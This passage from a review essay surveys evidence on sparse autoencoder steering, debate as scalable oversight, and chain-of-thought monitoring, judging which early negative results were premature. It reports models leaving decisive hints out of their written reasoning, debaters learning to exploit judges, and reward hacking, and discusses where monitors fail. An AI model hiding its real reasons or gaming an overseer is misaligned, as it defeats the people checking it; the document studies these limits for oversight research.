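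Some details of the test may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the catalogue's descriptions often focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result. For the smaller Gemma, they had to use autoencoders trained on the version without chat training, but that mismatch can't explain much because the scores were about as low on the larger Gemma. They also tried Anthropic's steering method, which fixes a latent at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, but it did worse on average.

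Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is still the right baseline for someone who only wants a concept to appear in the output. But researchers are interested in steering partly because users can bypass a prompt with a jailbreak, and these scores do not measure how well any of the methods resists jailbreaks.

### Choosing latents by their effects

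Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed poor steering results on the choice of latents. A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, so it shows what the latent responds to, but steering depends on how turning the latent up changes the output. Their argument resembles the older criticism that a network may not use what a probe finds in it.

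They measured this effect with an output score. They multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into word predictions. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction should promote most. They then ran the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and found the most likely of those 20 tokens. If that token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of size *V*, its value is

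(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*.

The output score is this value minus its value without steering. For any likely token, *r*/*V* is close to zero, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds.

Latents that mostly reflect the input were common in the first half of the network, and those that affect the output were common in the last third. Few latents did both. One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. At low strengths it had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if completing "primary school". A latent in a later layer had a score of 0.81 for words like "hair", and using it led the model to write about a girl in the crowd with "her hair a mess".

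Arad and colleagues then returned to the AxBench concepts for the larger Gemma and kept only the latents with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents in the new test, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents in the new test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
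| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods. But much of the rise appears in the second row, before any filtering. Within the new test, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, much less than threefold.

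Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge (they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet) may explain the higher starting point. Another possible reason is the order of averaging. AxBench calculates the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response and then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over five responses and then taking the harmonic mean of the three averages, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one response is fluent and relevant but lacks the concept, and another is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction. If each is rated 0 for what it lacks and 2 on everything else, both score 0 under AxBench's method, so their average is 0. Under the method Arad and colleagues describe, the three averages are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2.

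The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. In a separate random sample, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. A user whose concept matched one of the removed latents would have no good latent to steer with. For a fair comparison, Arad and colleagues would have had to score LoRA and prompting on only the surviving concepts, with the same judge and arithmetic.

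The main point holds despite these objections, because the filtered and unfiltered latents went through the same test. Selecting latents by what activates them is a poor way to choose them for steering, and AxBench had relied on it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found more evidence for this. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and gave each one a steering score and an interpretability score. For the interpretability score, a language model described each latent and then tried to predict which texts would activate it. The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

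Wang and colleagues also proposed selecting latents by how much turning one up changes the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This improved steering by an average of 53% over selecting by output score. Among the latents selected this way, interpretability and steering were no longer correlated. This counts against the original case for sparse autoencoders, which assumed that the latents people can understand would also be useful for controlling a model.

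### Relabelling the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected instead that the descriptions of the latents were at fault. If the catalogue mislabels a latent, a judge will find that steering has failed even when the latent works perfectly.

They replaced the descriptions with tags that people had attached to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For every latent and post they calculated the share of tokens on which the latent was active, and they predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then looked for the latent whose predictions best matched each tag. The usual measure of such a match is

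F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of tagged posts found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of tagged posts missed. Jørgensen and Hansen multiplied FP by a factor that depends on how common the tag is. With their settings it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of the posts.

Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent finds 40 of them with 10 false alarms, and another finds 30 with one false alarm. The first latent has the higher ordinary F1 score (0.53 against 0.46), but the second scores higher on the adjusted measure (0.43 against 0.33). The procedure therefore favours latents that rarely respond to posts on other topics, even if they miss many posts on the topic itself.

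The researchers discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then steered the larger Gemma model with the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. For several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen used the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported for the catalogue's descriptions, and did not train LoRA on the new tags. Prompting improved when they switched to the tags, probably because a tag like "baseball" is a simpler request than many of the descriptions. Training LoRA on the tags might have improved its score for the same reason.

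They also used the procedure to choose the concepts for testing it, keeping only the tags that had a closely matching latent. People who want to steer a model usually start with a concept and have to hope that a suitable latent exists. The procedure needs a large labelled dataset, although the attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they don't need labels. Someone with labels could calculate a difference in means or fine-tune the model instead.

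Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each latent separately, as AxBench had done for each concept. They mistakenly present this as a correction of AxBench, writing that Wu and colleagues had used a single strength for all latents. They did choose the strength more carefully, with 15 responses at each strength instead of AxBench's five, and this may have helped a little.

They report two further results that limit the claim. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is in some tension with the gains Arad and colleagues had obtained from it. They also did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different family of autoencoders.

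The new labels seem to be right. On the concept rating alone, the relabelled latents scored close to prompting, and the points they lost were mostly for relevance and fluency. Turning up the "baseball" latent produces text about baseball, which is good evidence that the label describes what the latent does and not just the posts on one website. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this kind of evidence the main value of steering with latents. They call the technique "controlled damage" and find it more useful in research than in a product.

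### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer another defence of sparse autoencoders. They accept that the method often loses at such tasks but argue that researchers have been testing it on the wrong ones. *Position*, the conference version of an argument they first made in 2025, divides tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, somebody names a concept and the method has to act on it. In discovery, the researcher has only a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the concept is the answer. The concept is "unknown" in the sense that the researcher could not have named it in advance, even if it turns out to be a familiar one like surprise.

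Their leading example is Rajiv Movva and colleagues' study of headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and used a language model's descriptions of those latents as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

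Peng and colleagues give a good reason to expect this pattern. Once an autoencoder has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks. They don't need the autoencoder after that, so a latent that misses half the relevant headlines does little harm, even though it would make a bad detector.

The two large negative studies fit both parts of the scheme. In both, the autoencoders did worse than probes at detection, but their latents helped the researchers notice faults in the data that nobody had been looking for, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless requests.

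The steering results fit this distinction less well. Arad and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, report respectable scores with concepts named in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such results are becoming more common and say they don't mean to rule out these uses. The distinction then describes where sparse autoencoders have an advantage over other methods, which is a weaker claim than saying it separates their successes from their failures.

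The scheme also compares tasks with different standards of success. A discovery method succeeds if it finds anything valuable, however much it misses, while a detector that misses many cases fails. The discovery standard is sensible for generating hypotheses but dangerous for safety, because the method may miss the concept that matters.

### Uses in AI laboratories

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Immediately after the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the activations. They also found that the model computes 36 + 59 by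 combining a latent for adding a number near 40 to one near 50 with another for the last digit. Training a probe for either mechanism would have been hard, because nobody would have known to look for it.

Researchers have also used latents to audit training data and compare models. In a second study, Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predicted which of two responses people preferred in the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings correctly in historical texts.

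Nick Jiang and colleagues also used latents to find differences between versions of a model, in a December 2025 paper that presents sparse autoencoders as a toolkit for analysing data. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped write the Google DeepMind post reporting that sparse autoencoders did worse than probes. That post had not ruled out using sparse autoencoders for this kind of exploration.

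Jiang and colleagues also report that the latents found bigger differences between datasets than language models did, and at lower cost.

These uses support the argument that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery. But Peng and colleagues don't report a case in which latents revealed a dangerous behaviour that other checks had missed in a released model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

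The most serious criticism since the benchmarks is that sparse autoencoders may not find the concepts a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four popular types of autoencoder with one latent for each direction, and set each autoencoder to use about 20 latents at a time.

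When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions; one found 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every example, found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

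This experiment tests discovery, the task at which sparse autoencoders are supposed to excel. It also shows why their successes at discovery are little evidence that they find every concept. An autoencoder that finds only the common concepts can still supply plenty of good hypotheses about headlines, but an auditor using it to look for a rare concept, such as an intention to deceive that is active in one conversation in 100,000, would probably miss it. The experiment is limited because nobody knows whether real models represent concepts as independent random directions. But failing in a simple artificial case is not a good sign for the harder one, and TopK's success in the first version shows that the task was possible.

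For real models, Korznikov and colleagues had no right answer to check the latents against, so they tested the usual measures of quality instead. They trained partly frozen autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If the measures detect real learning, the partly frozen autoencoders should score much worse than fully trained ones.

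The baselines often did nearly as well as the trained autoencoders. Language models could describe the latents of a soft-frozen autoencoder almost as accurately as those of a fully trained one, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. In detecting a known concept with a single latent, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. In the last test, causal editing, the researchers copied latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

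However, a soft-frozen autoencoder is not very random, because its decoder directions can still learn a great deal. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction *r*, but it can still become 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, where *f* is any perpendicular direction that training favours. Its similarity to *f* is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. The encoder is also free to learn.

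The strictly frozen versions are the better test, and they did worse on most measures. One type of autoencoder explained 85% of the variance when fully trained, 79% when soft-frozen and only about 60% with a frozen decoder or encoder. In causal editing, a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents were easy to describe.

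Detection with a single latent was the exception. At one setting, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.5. With more than 73,000 latents, one is likely to match almost any concept by chance. This measure is therefore very weak evidence of what an autoencoder has learned. The other measures do distinguish training from randomness, but less sharply than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

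### Untrained networks and changing dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues cite two related problems. One is that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable latents in transformers with random parameters, as Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025. Such a network has learned nothing, so the latents presumably reflect the text. The word "China" still changes a random network's activations in a consistent way, and an autoencoder can pick this up.

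Researchers who used probes had faced the same problem years earlier. They addressed it by comparing trained networks with untrained ones and by intervening on the activations, and both methods can also be applied to sparse autoencoders. Steering, which is a form of intervention, is particularly useful here because turning up a latent in an untrained network can't make it write sensibly about a topic such as China.

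Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents if they start from different random values. Suppose, for example, that the data consist of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. One dictionary of four latents could contain "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and another could contain the four combinations. Both reproduce the data perfectly, but the second would score better on the training objective because it needs only one latent per example instead of two. Most people would still call the first the true set of concepts. With thousands of latents, there are far more ways to divide up the data, and the random starting values can determine which one training reaches.

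Instability does little damage to a hypothesis that researchers have confirmed separately. If a latent leads them to suspect that surprise makes people click on headlines, and they confirm this with labelled headlines, it doesn't matter that another autoencoder would have missed it. Instability does weaken any claim that the dictionary lists a model's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen defend sparse autoencoders, but they warn that the list may be incomplete, citing Paulo and Belrose.

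### Which criticisms the replies answer

It was premature to conclude from AxBench that latents are useless for steering. Wu and colleagues tested latents selected and described by what activates them, and the replies show that latents chosen in other ways steer considerably better. The narrower conclusion that sparse autoencoders are not the best way to put a chosen concept into a model's output still holds, since even the filtered latents scored only about half as high as prompting. The replies also do not affect the comparison with probes, because selecting a latent for its effect on the output gives it no particular advantage as a detector.

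Neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen compared their latents with those of an autoencoder that has random parts. A soft-frozen autoencoder can match a trained one in causal editing, so it might also match one in steering. An easy test would be to apply the output score to the latents of a frozen autoencoder. If they steered just as well, the success of steering would be mostly due to selecting a few useful directions from a very large set, and would owe little to what the autoencoder had learned.

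That would hardly matter to somebody who only wants to steer a model, but it matters to anyone who reads the dictionary as an account of how the model thinks, which was the main hope in 2023 and 2024. None of the replies defends that reading. The early idea of guaranteeing safety by listing all of a model's concepts looks particularly weak, because three of the four types of autoencoder missed more than 90% of the planted directions, and retraining can produce a different list. If an auditor finds a latent that responds to deception, it is worth investigating, but failing to find one is no evidence that the model is honest.

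## Debate between models and the reading of written reasoning

Debate and the reading of written reasoning are methods of oversight that rely only on text that models write. Influence functions, by contrast, draw on a model's training data, and probes and sparse autoencoders draw on its activations. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The other method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Both regained support after discouraging results, but researchers now make different claims for them than the ones those results undermined.

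### The proposal for debate

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which stops working when the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue against each other instead. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

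In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can decide by checking this one line of argument instead of everything that might matter for the choice.

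The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought that only experiments could settle this, but they also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Their argument replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. It can handle NP if one strong model gives it a solution to check, and PSPACE if two perfect debaters argue in front of it. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

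For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must then give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are four up to 8 and two from 9 to 16, so if her counts add up to seven, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After four splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 15, and the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. Twenty splits would be enough for a million numbers.

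The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues called it an analogy. In their only experiment, which involved no language, two agents competed to convince a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Short arguments for readers who had the text

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version of debate on people. It used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story and wrote a short argument for one of two answers, supported by up to three quotes. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong.

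The judges had 90 seconds to decide and could see the whole story. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answer was tempting by both of the researchers' criteria, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding the quotes raised this to 73.3%. With both the quotes and the arguments, accuracy was 71.7%, no improvement over the quotes alone.

Neither writer answered the other, so this was hardly a debate. Parrish and colleagues suggested that several turns might be necessary and called their result "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of the format. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which they added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the better half of their judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges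 were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotes, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

This time the conclusion was broader. For answering reading-comprehension questions, the researchers wrote, debate "is not a helpful format".

### Judges who could not read the story

The next experiment used questions from the same dataset and involved two of the same researchers. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judges saw the arguments and short quotes that the software had checked against the story, but not the story itself. They could ask questions and end the debate whenever they liked.

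The baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. It represents a worst case of training on human ratings, where the model defends whatever it has said and nobody contradicts it. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was only just significant. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage, as judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

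Accuracy makes these results look better than they were. The judges also stated how probable they thought each answer was, and their score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they continued).

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who puts 90% on an answer after two further rounds scores −0.25 if it is right and −3.42 if it is wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and from −1.16 to −1.24 in the other three arrangements. In those three, they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, because confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores so much.

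A few months later, models succeeded as debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the stories from the judges and let the debaters use verified quotes. In each three-round debate, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy without the story and its accuracy with it.

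Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This matters for the original proposal because training would reward the models for persuading the judge.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judge's access to the story | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
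| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Writers | Full text, 90 seconds | 71.7% | not tested | 73.3% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Writers | Full text, up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | not tested | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotes only | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotes only | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotes only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
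| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotes only | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In the last column, the judges of 2022 had the story and the quotes, while those of 2024 had neither.

### Which change made the difference

Several things had changed at once. The debaters were more skilled, the debates could go on longer, and the judges could no longer read the story. Michael and colleagues suspected that the longer debates, the hidden story, and the judge's chance to ask questions all mattered.

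Later results suggest that the length of a debate and the judge's questions mattered little. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. The debaters' skill probably mattered more, because debate produced no gain with GPT-4 as the debater in 2023 but did with GPT-4 Turbo, using the best of 16 arguments.

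The judge's access to the story made the largest difference, because it sets the baseline that debate has to improve on. A reader with the text and the right quotes already gets about three-quarters of the answers right, while a judge with neither is close to guessing, so almost any honest information helps. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help people who can look things up. The 2023 and 2024 experiments tested whether people who depend on others for the facts do better with two opposed advisers than with one. A negative result in the first case is therefore compatible with a positive result in the second.

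The narrow finding of 2022 reappeared even in the most favourable study, in which Khan and colleagues tested debates with only quotes, only arguments, and both. Their model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, since a debater defending the wrong answer can make things up in an argument but not in a verified quote.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

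A future model might know facts that its overseers don't, and it might also reason better than they do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations at Google DeepMind. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges.

Debate generally led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were mixed. When the task came with an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. All the judges did better still when they could read the article. On questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate significantly helped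 GPT-3.5 but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the weakest and strongest judges did better without it. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. It may well be easier to refute a lie than to tell one, but the refutation only helps if the judge recognises it.

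Debate did better in a more realistic version, where the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges were about as likely to believe a lone consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In a debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### Work on debate in 2025 and 2026

Theorists have studied cases where the original argument fails. In early experiments on physics questions, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could identify the faulty step. If one step in 100 is wrong and the honest debater has to pick one at random, it exposes the error only 1% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent responses.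 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new protocol in 2025 to reduce this problem, and in 2026 they analysed how much human oversight debate requires. Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that diverse juries might help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to problems that the judge can see in full. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

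Each judge's score was the average of its F1 for correct solutions and its F1 for incorrect ones, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 74% accurate but scores only 0.43, the average of 0.85 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones.

Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no significant effect on the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of those three pairs gained 7 points. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the gain came from a single independent criticism.

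Exchanges of arguments and counter-arguments were central to the 2018 proposal, but they have contributed little in experiments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Training against an opponent may still be worthwhile. A one-turn debate looks exactly like two consultants arguing for opposite answers, yet the judges did better with models trained by debating than with models trained as consultants. Carro and colleagues also cite two training experiments from 2026. In one, the debaters learned to exploit the judge even as accuracy rose. In the other, training by debate reduced reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the developers wanted) compared with a standard method.

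In their own experiment, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people's beliefs about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text to quote from. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. The rise was significant, but the debate group had started 10 points below the consultancy group, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. The rise on related questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant.

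Cognitive biases can also mislead human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Rewriting one side's arguments to exploit common biases, for example with jargon or extra length, moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The shift occurred whether or not that side was right.

### How far the 2022 verdict on debate went

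The field never really dismissed debate. The negative results came from one group, and some of its members were running new experiments within months. The first paper stated its findings carefully. The second concluded that debate does not help with reading comprehension, which was premature because it had tested only short exchanges and judges with access to the text. Its narrower finding about judges who can consult the text has held.

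The favourable papers were not much more careful. The title of Khan and colleagues' paper mentions neither the hidden stories nor the verified quotes, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect on other tasks. Debate regained support mostly because researchers tested it for a different use, supervising experts who have information the judge lacks. It still has no consistent advantage for a judge who can see the whole problem.

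### Reasons that models leave out

Language models usually do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can then read the steps, or have another model read them, to find out why the model did something or to catch it misbehaving. This is useful only if the text at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. A 2025 Anthropic study tested newer models that reason at length by putting hints in their prompts. In one example, quoted in the LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the prompt says a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The models switched to the hinted answer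 far more often than to any other, but often left the hint out of their reasoning.

A network can use information that its written reasoning omits. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the simplest picture of written reasoning, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Anything that changed the answer would then have to appear in the reasoning first. Experiments by Turpin and colleagues refuted this picture, so written reasoning is not a complete explanation of an answer.

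Many researchers had treated chains of thought as a way of interpreting the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did so. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI and 63% among those on autonomous systems, although these groups contained only 42 and 27 papers.

Others went to the opposite extreme. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, complained in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that people often took such results to mean that written reasoning is useless for analysing and monitoring models. METR was arguing against this view, so it may have overstated how common the view was.

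### What written reasoning can still reveal

METR proposed treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. A model can follow a hint that the answer is A without writing anything about it, because the hint takes no working out. If a clue takes many steps to decode, the model may need to write some of them down to use it.

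METR gave models questions that they could answer only by using clues. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue. This supports the claim that the text is useful for detecting complex behaviour, even if it omits simpler influences. The result is compatible with the earlier experiments, which mostly used hints that took no work to use.

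Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, because no short text can describe everything that happens inside a network. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length. As in the dispute over how to test influence functions, however, two measures can give different results because they measure different things. Passing one doesn't cancel a failure on the other, since a reader still can't tell from a text that omits a hint whether the hint influenced the answer.

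The hint test is also limited to cases in which the hint changes the model's answer, because otherwise the written reasoning has no influence to disclose. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models, which made the company's existing tests less informative.

### Evidence from 2026

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when misleading hints influenced the answers of open-weight reasoning models, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. This is a better result for written reasoning than the earlier studies suggest, especially since simple hints are the hardest case for it. Monitors still need other safeguards, however, because some influence appears in neither the reasoning nor the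 answer.

Other work supports METR's distinction between influences that shape the reasoning and those that bypass it. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitoring worked less well on the MonitorBench benchmark when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning.

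The original studies of written reasoning were therefore right that a model's stated reasons can omit what decided its answer, so a clean chain of thought does not show that the model did nothing wrong. Readers applied this narrow claim too broadly. METR's results are good evidence that a suspicious chain of thought is still useful as a warning. However, those results depend on the models of 2025 needing to write out some of their reasoning, and a stronger model might be able to use the same clues without writing anything.

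## Whether a dismissal can be as premature as the enthusiasm before it

Readers took the early studies of written reasoning to prove more than they did, and something similar happened with influence functions and sparse autoencoders. That suggests a general argument:

1. A negative result tests one version of a method, against one yardstick, for one purpose.
2. The field's verdict often covers other versions and other purposes as well.
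3. Researchers do little further work on a method they have dropped, so they correct a wrong dismissal less often than wrong enthusiasm.

If the first two statements are true, a dismissal can go beyond its evidence as easily as enthusiasm can. The third would make a mistaken dismissal last longer, but it does not make a dismissal more premature.

### How much a negative result covers

Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a test that was too narrow to rule it out. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have revealed it, but doctors mostly used silver stains on nerve tissue. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry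 Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

Palmer's sample was large, but every slide had the same flaw. The 2020 tests of influence functions had a similar weakness, because their benchmark measured something else and testing more networks could not fix that.

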